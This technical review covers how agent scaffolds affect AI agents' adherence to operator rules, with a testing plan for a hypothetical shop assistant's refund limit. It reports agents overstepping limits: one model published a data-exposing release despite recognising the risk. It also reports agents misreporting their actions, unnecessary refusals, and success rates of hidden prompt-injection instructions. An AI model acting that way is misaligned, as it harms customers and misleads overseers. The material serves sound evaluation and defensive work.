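*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. It tests whether coding agents avoid damage that nobody has explicitly warned them about, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. Some of the tasks also contain planted instructions. The researchers ran 13 models on the same 100 tasks in three scaffolds. On average, the agents did something harmful in 70.5% of the runs they counted in a loop the researchers had written themselves, 67.8% in LangGraph and 68.0% in Pi.

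The models also ranked much the same under each scaffold, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between pairs of scaffolds. This suggests that large changes in individual models weren't simply cancelling out, although with 100 tasks per model, a change of a few points in one model would be hard to see.

Only runs in which the agent was able to do the task counted. Agents failed or refused unnecessarily in 11% of runs in the researchers' own loop, and this rate roughly doubled in the other two scaffolds. That increase was the largest change between scaffolds, and measuring only the harm rate would have missed it.

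Two reasons count against applying this result to Robin. The three scaffolds were similar, since each runs a basic loop around the model and Hu and colleagues gave all of them the same tasks and starting environment. More importantly, no operator had written down what the agents must not do, so the prompts contained no such rules that a change of scaffold could weaken.

Developers train some models with a particular scaffold, which may give those models an advantage in their makers' own software. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran five models both in the software associated with their makers and in a shared scaffold. The 656 cases mostly test whether an agent establishes the facts before it acts, for example by checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. The Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models scored 2.1 to 5.5 points higher in their makers'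 software, but GLM-5.2 scored 3.3 points lower.

Liu and colleagues found larger differences, again in both directions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and in each maker's own coding agent. Adherence to limits on tools, records and information rose from 0.34 in OpenClaw to 0.43 in Claude Code for Opus, and from 0.38 to 0.53 for Sonnet. GPT-5.4's adherence fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex.

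GPT-5.4 also completed more of its work in Codex and took many more actions there. Across the study, violations became more common as agents took more actions. A scaffold can therefore increase violations just by getting the model to do more, because each extra action is another chance to break a rule. In Robin's case, the shop would want to know how many forbidden refunds the assistant issued and how many refund requests it handled.

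### Resistance to attack

The largest differences come from tests in which someone is trying to cause harm. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks with a hazard in the request or in material the agent reads while working. Each task also had a harmless version, so that an agent wouldn't be rated safe merely because it couldn't do the work. They ran each task four times and counted it as a failure if any run caused harm.

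GLM-5.3 failed 28.4% of the tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and 77.0% in Codex, though it passed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. This difference in failure rates was by far the largest in the study. Kimi K3's failure rate, for instance, stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% across all five scaffolds.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's own instructions are responsible. Codex tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in, and then to publish the release. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered stopping. But it reasoned that it couldn't stop to ask because the scaffold had told it to work autonomously, and it published the release. In another Codex run, the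 same model decided that the instruction didn't justify ignoring safety, and it stopped.

A new scaffold could plausibly weaken an operator's rule in the same way. The prompt containing Robin's refund limit would also contain a vendor's line about finishing the job, which the shop might never have read. But the researchers did not report rerunning the tasks without the line, so it may not explain GLM-5.3's result. Kimi K3 failed only 4 points more often in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent.

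*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in three personal-assistant scaffolds on ordinary tasks with a hostile instruction hidden in the material. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot, though the model finished at least 92% of its legitimate tasks in each. Many of the OpenClaw attacks succeeded even though GLM-5.2 pointed out a concrete risk, which it did in 92% of runs there.

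By contrast, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTBENCH*, conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold. Attack success ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in one scaffold, and from 73.7% to 94.4% across six scaffolds with one model. They are probably right that changing the model can make a bigger difference. But both ranges end at the same number, which suggests that they compared the scaffolds using their most vulnerable model, leaving little room for a scaffold to increase attack success. Feng and colleagues' weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, also had little room to get worse, failing between 89% and 98% of tasks wherever they ran it. Even so, a 21-point difference between scaffolds is large.

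### Why the estimates differ

Part of the dispute disappears when averages are shown alongside results for single models. The table gives both, in percentage points, for the five studies that report suitable figures. The averages for the last three studies weight each model equally.

| Study | What it measured | Spread between scaffold averages | Largest spread within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
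| Gringras | Answers to safety questions | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Huyut | A bank's written rules | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Establishing facts before acting | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Avoiding harm in hazardous coding tasks | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| Bai and colleagues | Resistance to hidden instructions | 22.2 | 42.1 |

The row for Feng and colleagues covers only the three scaffolds in which they ran all 11 models, so it leaves out GLM-5.3's result in Codex. The average failure rate was similar in all three, between 54% and 57%, but GLM-5.3's rate changed by 17 points.

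Some of the gap between the columns is unavoidable. If $d_i$ is the change in model $i$ after a swap, the average change over $m$ models is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

The average change across models cannot exceed the largest single change, and it is zero when gains and losses cancel. For Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 on sycophancy, the average of −16.8 and +18.8 is +1.0. Picking the largest spread also favours models that happened to have an unlucky run. But the shop uses one model, so it needs that model's result rather than an average over several.

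The rest of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Models are trained to avoid biased answers, and in Gringras's test this reluctance weakened mainly when the scaffold changed the question or told the model to reconsider. For an operator's written rule, it matters whether the scaffold puts the manual in the prompt or behind a search tool, and whether anything rereads the manual before an action goes through. In attack tests, the scaffold also controls what hostile text the model reads and what the model can do in response, which may be why Bai and colleagues found the largest spreads.

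This explanation fits the evidence only loosely. The studies also used different models, and some compared scaffolds that were much more alike than others. Of these experiments, only Huyut's measures how well agents follow rules that an operator wrote and showed them. Its four models were fairly small and had reasoning switched off. A stronger model might count the days correctly and search for the policy more carefully, so the scaffold would matter less. It might also follow a new vendor's instructions more faithfully, including those that conflict with the shop's.

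## Building a test suite for rules written in prompts

Very few of the tests that developers write for AI agents involve the prompt. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*. They randomly sampled 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications and read them by hand. In each sample, about 1% of the tests (roughly four) concerned prompts and about 5% concerned the model. Tools, parsers and similar ordinary code accounted for about 30% of the tests in frameworks and 40% in applications.

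These were unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, so teams that test their prompts with separate evaluation scripts would appear to test less than they do. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked more widely at 157 popular open-source agents and found conventional tests in 137 and some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test in 78. But they recorded only whether such tests existed, so even those 78 agents may have no tests for the rules in their prompts.

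Meanwhile, prompts keep changing. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 code repositories. Developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it. Of their edits to a particular part of a prompt, 60% changed an instruction or constraint and only 3% changed the model's role. Developers therefore edit text like Robin's refund limit far more often than text like its name.

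Only 22% of the notes that developers attached to these changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were little more than "Tweak prompts". At least 15 edits made a prompt contradict itself. For example, one prompt specified chapters of a meaningful length, "not short", and later included "Keep it short!"

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether documented changes had the effect their developers intended. Of 101 projects, only seven had tests or example inputs they could use. The output changed as intended in four of these, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits go wrong, but the other 94 apparently had no easy way to check whether their own edits had worked.

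The software around the model also gets less testing than it needs. Xiong, Ge and colleagues studied the code that handles model output in ten widely used agents, including OpenClaw (*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, 2026). On average, the agents' tests ran 44% of that code's lines. When the researchers inserted small faults, the tests detected 34% of them, with a range from 4% to 71%.

Policy checks were tested more thoroughly than most of this code. The tests exercised every outcome for half of the 30 policy checks in the sample, but for only 14% of the decisions about how agents coordinate their work. A rule that has to reach a worker through a coordinator depends on those decisions. A test generator built by Xiong and colleagues found 122 bugs in these agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them when the study came out.

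All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, and a company with a customer-service team may well test more. Still, a shop that starts from a typical agent framework probably won't find tests for its own rules included.

### Cases on both sides of each limit

The refund limit is the easiest of Robin's rules to turn into test cases because it contains a number. Mistakes are likely near that number, so the shop needs cases just below and just above it, as well as ordinary ones.

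| Refund requested | Manager's approval | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dollars | None | Pay 60 dollars |
| 100 dollars | None | Pay 100 dollars |
| 101 dollars | None | Pay nothing yet, ask a manager |
| 140 dollars | None | Pay nothing yet, ask a manager |
| 140 dollars | On record | Pay 140 dollars |
| 140 dollars | Customer mentions one, none on record | Pay nothing yet, ask a manager |

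Half of these cases are permitted requests, which test for over-refusal. Each should match a forbidden case as closely as possible. If both cases have the same customer, cracked coffee machine and wording, and only the approval differs, a different result is probably due to the approval.

Writing the cases often shows that a rule is unclear. Suppose a customer gets 70 dollars back for a cracked water tank and then asks for another 70 for the damaged base of the same machine. It's unclear from the returns policy whether the limit applies to each refund, each order or each conversation. The banks in the experiments by Yu and by Huyut had rules about this, but the shop has to decide before it can grade the case. It should probably also rewrite the rule, since Robin can't guess the answer any better than the tester can.

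The forbidden requests should mostly come from honest customers with a good reason to want the money. A suite full of tricks only measures resistance to attack, and Robin could keep resisting tricks while starting to overpay polite customers. Each request also has to contain everything Robin needs to act, as in Chen's experiment. Otherwise Robin might not pay simply because an order number is missing, and the test would count that as following the rule.

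The scope rule clearly allows "when will my parcel arrive?" and clearly excludes a question about fractions. A customer who asks how to descale the machine she has just bought is near the edge, so someone at the shop has to decide whether Robin should help. The persona needs difficult cases, such as a customer who is angry, asks directly who she is talking to, or has a complaint that is hard to answer briefly.

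It's easy to write 50 versions of the coffee machine complaint and nothing about late deliveries. *TAI3* (2025), a method for testing whether agents carry out what users intend, deals with this by grouping possible requests by meaning. It reports the share of groups in which it found at least one error within a fixed number of attempts. The shop could group its cases by the reason for the refund, whether the amount is over the limit and whether there is an approval, so that an empty group would be easy to see.

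Some teams set a fixed pass mark for the whole suite. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), the agent has to complete 80% of tasks, although it normally completes about 92 to 95%. The margin prevents false alarms, but a fall from 93% to 82% would still pass. The same framework has a safety threshold of 95%, which Robin would meet even if it went from never overpaying to overpaying in 4% of cases. A regression test should compare the new scaffold with the old one on the same cases, even if the suite also has a pass mark.

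### The same request at different points in a session

A customer can ask for 140 dollars in her first message or after an hour of conversation. The experiments in the earlier sections suggest running each case in at least five conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | What can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a session | Send the request first | Nothing much, so it serves as the baseline |
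| Late in a long session | Put a harmless recorded conversation before the request | The history is shorter than real ones or already contains a violation |
| After compaction | Fill the context window until the scaffold compacts it | Compaction never happens, or a tester writes the summary |
| After delegation | Use a request that the coordinator passes to a worker | The coordinator handles the request itself |
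| With tools on | Connect a copy of the refund tool that moves no money | The copy rejects forbidden calls, and nobody counts the attempts |

The shop should use its own logs to decide how long the long test session needs to be. If one customer in a hundred reaches 80 turns, a ten-turn test is little evidence of how the rules will hold up in that customer's session. Tests should also cover elapsed time, because Claude Code's tests missed the bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A tester can usually move the scaffold's clock forward instead of waiting.

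In a compaction test, the scaffold has to write the summary itself, using the same model and settings as in production. The shop would learn more from running ten sessions, each with its own summary continued five times, than from continuing a single summary 50 times.

The test copy of the refund tool should accept and record any amount, so the shop can see what Robin would do if the prompt were the only safeguard. If the real tool has a check in code, the shop also needs a few runs with the check turned on, to confirm that it still blocks a $140 refund and allows a $60 one.

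These conditions can occur together, as when a long session is compacted and then delegated. Even without combinations, forty cases in five conditions make 200 conversations, and each needs repeating because a model doesn't always respond the same way. The next section covers how many times to repeat them.

### Grading what the agent did

A few lines of code can grade tests of the refund limit. The code adds up the amounts in the refund calls in the tool trace, checks for an approval number and compares the total with 100 dollars. In a permitted case, it compares the total with what the customer should have received. Code gives the same grade every time and costs almost nothing to run. The grade also doesn't depend on the agent's messages, which in Huyut's bank sometimes denied what the agent had just done.

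*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test AI agents. Their software records each turn of a conversation as a trace, with an entry for every model call, memory access and tool call. The tests contain assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. In one test, a driver asks the agent to change her phone number, and the assertion is that the agent called the update tool with the new number. The same assertion works if she asks in German or Chinese, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the reply.

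Most of Kohl and colleagues' examples assert that a call took place. A refund limit needs the opposite assertion, that no refund above 100 dollars took place without approval. That test also passes if Robin crashes, can't find the order or never receives the customer's message. The matching permitted case, a 60-dollar refund, helps detect these failures. If Robin doesn't pay it in the same set-up, a pass on the 140-dollar request is no evidence that Robin follows the rule.

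Kohl and colleagues also use mocks, which are scripted stand-ins for the model. In one test, scripted replies take the assistant through a greeting and a vehicle check, and then the real model has to book an appointment for winter tyres. Mocks can bring Robin to a particular point in a conversation in the same way, without running the model for the earlier turns. But the real model must write the reply that the test grades. A test with a scripted reply can check that the scaffold passes a refund call to the right tool, but not whether the model would have made the call.

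They report fewer manual checks and quicker diagnosis, but didn't compare teams with and without the method. Tests of the driver assistant ran 96% of its code, far more than tests of the average open-source agent do. That figure covers the ordinary code around the model, so a suite could reach 100% and still contain no case above the refund limit.

A simple program can't tell whether a reply sounds friendly, so a second model can judge tone, preferably by answering a narrow question such as "Is this reply friendly towards the customer?" The shop should keep the judge's model version and instructions fixed, or a change in the judge may look like a change in Robin. People should also label a sample of replies so the shop can estimate how often the judge is wrong.

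Code can do some checks more reliably than a model judge. Hasan and colleagues include a test in which a model checks whether an answer contains a certain company's name, and the test passes if the model's score is at least 0.7. Searching for the name with code would be more reliable. The same test also has the model check that no other company appears, which is a better use of a judge unless the developer has a full list of companies. For Robin, code can check the assistant's name and count the words in a reply, and the judge can assess friendliness.

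### Snapshots of the assembled prompt

Before testing whether Robin obeys the refund limit, the shop can check whether the limit reaches the model. A snapshot test saves a correct output once and fails whenever a later output differs from it. Here, the output is the complete request the scaffold is about to send, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, pasted documents and conversation. The test intercepts this request and compares it with the saved copy without calling the model, so it can run in seconds after every code change.

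Some parts of the request will always differ, such as the date and the order number, so the test replaces them with placeholders. When something else differs, a developer has to look at the change and either fix it or approve a new snapshot. After a few dozen harmless changes, people tend to approve without reading. A few specific assertions are therefore useful as well:

- The refund limit appears exactly once, and the amount is 100 dollars.
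- It is in the message and role where the shop meant to put it.
- No sentence from a list of retired instructions appears.
- Every worker that can use the refund tool also receives the limit.

The first of these catches a missing, duplicated or outdated rule. The third is meant to catch failures like Grok's in July 2025, when an update restored old instructions. It would have caught that one only if it captured the prompt after the upstream code had added its text, since the main prompt file would have looked normal.

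The test needs to cover later turns too. The agent called Paul received its persona on the first turn and lost it on the second, so a test that checked only the opening request would have passed. The shop can save a request from each of the five conditions and another from a session that the scaffold has closed and resumed.

Snapshot tests are an old technique, but agent developers rarely use them. Counting those written for any purpose, Hasan and colleagues found them in 5.3% of the framework tests and 0.5% of the application tests. One project in Dai and colleagues' sample has tests close to what Robin needs. They check that every prompt for a subagent begins with a fixed system header and that the system text, file contents and user's text come in the right order.

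A snapshot can't show whether the model will follow the rule, and it gives little protection against a harmful line that someone added on purpose. The length limit in Claude Code's prompt would have shown up as a change, but a reviewer would presumably have approved it because the team wanted it there. The same goes for a marketing line about making every customer happy. A reviewer might notice a line that plainly contradicts the refund limit, but not one that only makes Robin a little more generous.

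The method also has two limits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers rearrange or add text after the request leaves the shop, so the test can't check those changes. A model writes a new compaction summary each time, so the summary never matches a saved copy exactly. Code can check that the summary contains "100 dollars" but not whether the rule has been weakened, so summaries need behavioural tests.

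### Replaying a recorded failure

If Robin overpays a real customer, the shop will want a test to keep that from happening again. Repeating the customer's request may not be enough, because the model may respond differently and the order database may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can later replay some of them from the recording and run the others live with new code.

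They tested it on six small incidents they built themselves. In one, the agent issues a refund but takes the amount from the order's identification number, and the fix is a cap in the refund tool. The test replays the model's first output, which contains the bad amount, and runs the tool live. It fails with the old tool, which pays the refund, and passes with the repaired tool, which rejects it.

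Replaying everything, including the tool's recorded response, would be useless here because the refund went through in the recording, so the test would fail both before and after the fix. Chronicle's selective replay gave the right result for the faulty code, the fix and a harmless edit in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and assertions together, so this result mainly shows that the mechanism works.

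A harder test used 192 slightly altered versions of the repaired tools. Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them, and replaying everything detected none. None of the 141 undetected versions let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of them could not be detected from these recordings, because each recording contained only one input and the alteration didn't change the result for that input. A recording of Robin's 140-dollar refund has the same weakness. If someone accidentally changed the limit in the code to 120 dollars, the tool would still block 140 and the test would pass. The 101-dollar case in the main suite would catch the mistake.

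To test a rule in a prompt, the shop has to divide the recording differently. A recorded model output can't react to a new system prompt, so the model has to run live from the point where it makes the decision. The earlier conversation and the order lookup can come from the recording. Chronicle allows this in principle, but Chawla and Koul used a predictable stand-in for the model in all six incidents, so they haven't shown how well the method works when a real model answers differently each time.

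If the live model takes an extra step, the rest of the recording may no longer fit. Chronicle stops with an error when the number of calls to a recorded part changes, but it doesn't detect changes in their order. For Robin, it is probably simplest to replay everything up to the customer's request and run the rest live with the test copy of the refund tool. xAI did something similar when it reran the threads that had led to Grok's worst posts.

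### Removing one line at a time

Ablation, which xAI and Anthropic used to find harmful lines after a failure, can also be part of a test suite. For line $i$ of the prompt, the shop measures

$$\Delta_i = v(M, S_{-i}) - v(M, S)$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the same scaffold without that line. If removing the line about happy customers lowers the violation rate from 15% to 3%, then $\Delta_i$ is −12 percentage points, and the line is a likely cause of the trouble. The same subtraction with the over-refusal rate finds lines that make Robin too strict.

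The shop should also run the refund case without the limit, before any release has gone wrong. Robin should then overpay much more often. If it still refuses to pay 140 dollars, perhaps because the request looks suspicious or the model is already cautious with money, the case doesn't test the rule. In Chen's runs without any rule, models took the forbidden action less than half the time, so in most of those runs they would have seemed to be following the rule.

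Ablation hasn't been used for long to test prompts, and it misses some causes. Suppose the line about happy customers and a vendor's line about always finishing the job are each enough to make Robin overpay. If the shop removes only one, Robin still overpays because of the other, so both lines look harmless. The shop has to remove both at once to find them.

### Pairs of modules

Testing pairs quickly becomes expensive. Each of $n$ modules can pair with $n-1$ others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is

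$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A prompt with 12 modules has 66 pairs, and one with 40 modules has 780. Running the whole suite for each would be impractical.

The shop often doesn't need to test pairs of modules separately. If Robin receives all 12 modules with every request, a test of the complete prompt already includes every pair and could reveal any harmful combination. Testing pairs is useful when the shop is looking for the cause of a regression. It is also useful when the scaffold chooses modules for each conversation, for instance by adding the voucher rules only for customers who have a voucher, because customers may then meet combinations that nobody has tested. If only one module has changed, the shop can reasonably begin with the 11 pairs that include it.

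Random sampling can cover the rest. Suppose each test prompt includes each module with a probability of one half. Any given pair is then absent from a quarter of the prompts, and the chance that $k$ prompts never leave out both modules is

$$\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

With 20 prompts, the chance of missing a given pair is about 0.3%, so the expected number missed among 66 pairs is 0.2. With 780 pairs, nearly twelve times as many, 30 prompts are enough to bring the expected number below 0.2. The same calculation applies to prompts that include both modules.

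A planned selection needs even fewer prompts. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, chooses combinations so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. For 12 modules that can each be on or off, seven prompts cover all four on/off combinations of every pair, and for 40 modules nine prompts do. The shop can also treat session length, compaction, delegation and tools as settings.

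But including a pair of modules in the tests is much easier than detecting its effect. If a pair occurs in only two of seven prompts, a rise in violations there could come from another module or from chance. A small selection is good for finding combinations in which Robin fails badly. The shop would then have to retest the suspicious combinations and remove modules until it found the cause. The selection could still miss a problem that occurs only when three modules are present together.

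### Choosing which cases to run first

Even with few prompts, the full suite may take too long to run after every edit. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari and Olsthoorn, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tests without running the agent first, using ten benchmarks with results from 12 to 101 agents each. When only 20% of the tasks could be run, a method called Category Partition gave the lowest typical error on five of the benchmarks. It groups tasks by their characteristics and picks from across the groups, much like the grouping of refund requests above.

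The error here is in the estimate of an agent's overall success rate, and even an accurate estimate can miss a regression in one rule. If refund cases make up 5% of the suite and Robin starts failing all of them, its overall score falls by about 5 points, and gains on other cases could hide the drop. Looking at single cases can suggest a regression where there is none, because a model that passed a case yesterday may fail it today by chance.

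Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, therefore work with groups of similar cases, which they call slices. CASPER first runs the entire suite on the old version and extracts ten measurements from the logs, such as how much of its time the agent spent on testing. A search program then tries many ways of dividing up the cases. It prefers slices whose cases have similar measurements and mostly pass or mostly fail together. For a slice $S$, the measure of disagreement is

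$$1 - \frac{\text{cases in } S \text{ with the more common result}}{\text{all cases in } S}$$

so a slice with nine passes and one failure scores 0.1.

After a change, CASPER runs a few representative cases from each slice on the new version. A statistical model trained on the old logs then uses the agent's new behaviour to estimate how much more likely failure has become in each slice. CASPER ranks the slices by this estimate, and the developer runs every case in the highest-ranked ones. In principle, this can detect a change in how the agent works before many cases have failed.

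Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on agents that fix reported software bugs, with changes to the prompt and the model. It ranked slices with real regressions higher than a random order did, on every dataset and at every testing budget. Its slices were also more consistent than those of two standard clustering methods. But random order is a weak baseline, because a developer who has just edited the voucher rules would test the voucher cases first. Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with that approach.

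To use the method on Robin, the shop would have to replace several of the ten measurements, which concern edited files, with its own, such as whether Robin looked up the order before it paid. A bigger problem is that an assistant that follows its rules rarely fails. With the old scaffold, Robin overpaid in four of the 200 test conversations from the first section. With so few failures, almost any way of dividing up the conversations gives consistent slices, and a statistical model has very little to learn from. CASPER seems better suited to tasks that agents often fail.

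A simpler plan is probably enough for a shop with only a few important rules. After every edit, the shop can run the snapshot tests, which cost almost nothing, and the recorded failures that need no live model. The refund cases are few and their failures cost money, so the shop can run them in all five conditions before each release. It can run a different sample of the scope and persona cases each time, and all of them when it replaces the whole scaffold.

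## Telling a regression from chance variation

Suppose Robin passed a test case last week but fails it on the new scaffold by paying a 140-dollar refund. The new scaffold may have weakened the refund limit, or Robin may have been failing that case in one run out of ten all along.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model gives a score to every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

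$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Answers to the same prompt often still vary between runs, though they should be identical.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one the model picks. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation at temperature zero to changes in server load, which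 change the batch size.

One lab sent a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a company that uses a model through a provider usually can't install such software. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't affect how requests are batched.

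A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow into a different result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one programming task at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

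Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 tasks. The success rates of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero didn't reliably narrow this range, and in one scaffold it lowered a model's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Results from tests at temperature zero therefore may not hold for a product that runs at a higher temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. None of the scaffolds in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used compaction, which probably adds more variation.

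Suppose Robin fails a case in 10% of runs under both scaffolds. The chance that it passes with the old scaffold and fails with the new one is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. With 40 such cases, the shop would see an average of 3.6 new failures after a release that didn't change Robin's failure rate. It would also see about as many old failures disappear, so it should count both.

### Comparing the same cases under both scaffolds

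Suppose the shop runs 400 different cases once with each scaffold. Robin breaks the rule in 8 cases with the old scaffold and in 20 with the new one, so the violation rate rises from 2% to 5%. Five cases fail with both scaffolds.

| | New scaffold: rule followed | New scaffold: rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Old scaffold: rule followed** | 377 | 15 |
| **Old scaffold: rule broken** | 3 | 5 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 18 cases with different results. If the scaffold made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

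$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{2 \times 988}{262{,}144} \approx 0.008$$

Chance alone would produce such a split less than once in a hundred comparisons. A standard test that ignores the pairing and compares only 8 out of 400 with 20 out of 400 gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Pairing helps because some requests are harder than others, and both scaffolds face the same hard ones. The variance of the difference between two rates is

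$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{new}} - \hat v_{\text{old}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{new}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat v_{\text{new}}, \hat v_{\text{old}})$$

When the same cases tend to fail under both scaffolds, the covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. In the example, the standard error of the 3-point rise is 1.05 points with pairing and 1.30 without. An unpaired test would need about 50% more cases to be as precise.

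The gain from pairing can be much larger. In Huyut's comparison of the bank's assistant with and without the long customer memory, the pairs whose results differed split 11 to 2. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02 for that split, while an unpaired test on the same totals gives about 0.4. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.02 suggests, because McNemar's test treats every pair as independent and the 624 pairs came from four models and only 39 basic scenarios.

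The shop should also run both scaffolds at the same time on the same servers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the regression in the example. If the shop ran the old scaffold on Monday and the new one on Friday, McNemar's test couldn't separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns for a similar reason that a small p-value from one run of each system doesn't establish that the systems differ. Several runs on different days protect against this mistake better than one large run.

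### What zero violations prove

A suite with no violations looks reassuring, but what it proves depends on its size. If the true violation rate is $q$ and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

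Chen's experiment had 27 runs for each model and condition, and many of those sets contained no violations. With $n = 27$, the formula gives an upper limit of 10.5%, so a model that breaks the rule in one run out of ten could have shown no violations. Chen's larger follow-up, with 270 runs per condition across five models, gives an upper limit of 1.4%.

To show that Robin breaks the refund limit less than 1% of the time, the shop needs 299 runs without a violation. A test designed to allow one violation needs about 470 runs. Even a 1% rate means ten forbidden refunds for every 1,000 customers who ask for one.

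### Repeats of one case

The calculation above assumes independent runs, but Chen's 27 runs were of nine tasks, three times each. Repeats of a task tend to give the same result, so they add less information than new tasks do.

If a suite has $n$ cases with $k$ runs each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same case, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent runs:

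$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Lin and Liu ran 12 job descriptions three times each and measured a correlation of 0.925. That gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{36}{1 + 2 \times 0.925} \approx 13$$

so the 24 extra runs were worth about one new job description. More repeats would hardly have helped, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $n/\rho$, which is also about 13 here.

Lin and Liu measured this correlation on a score from 1 to 5, and pass-or-fail results can vary much more. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected similar numbers each time, 9 and then 8, but gave the same verdict on only 11 items. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.22. At that level, 12 cases run three times would be worth 25 independent runs.

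So the right number of repeats depends on the rule. The shop can run each case twice with the old scaffold and see how often the results agree. If they nearly always agree, it should spend its budget on new cases rather than repeats. If they often differ, three to five runs per case are worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, where the cases range evenly from very easy to very hard, running each case twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs would reduce it further, but never by more than two thirds in total.

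The formula describes how precisely a suite measures one scaffold. In a paired comparison, stable differences between cases cancel, so the relevant factor is how similar the *change* is each time the shop repeats a case. A safe method is to average each case's runs under each scaffold, subtract one average from the other, and treat the 400 differences as the data. Paraphrases of one request need the same care. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and counted them as a single unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error look a third of its true size.

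### Showing that the new scaffold is no worse

If a team releases a new scaffold whenever a test finds no significant rise in violations, a smaller test makes release more likely because it is less able to detect a rise. Suppose one of 40 cases fails with the old scaffold, and that case and three others fail with the new one. The violation rate has risen from 2.5% to 10%, but McNemar's exact test gives $p = 0.25$. If fewer than six cases have different results under the two scaffolds, the two-sided test can't reach the 5% level, even if all of them are new failures.

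Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the new scaffold. Before the test, the shop chooses a margin $m$, the largest rise in violations it is willing to accept. It releases only if the data rule out a larger rise:

$$\hat d + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} < m$$

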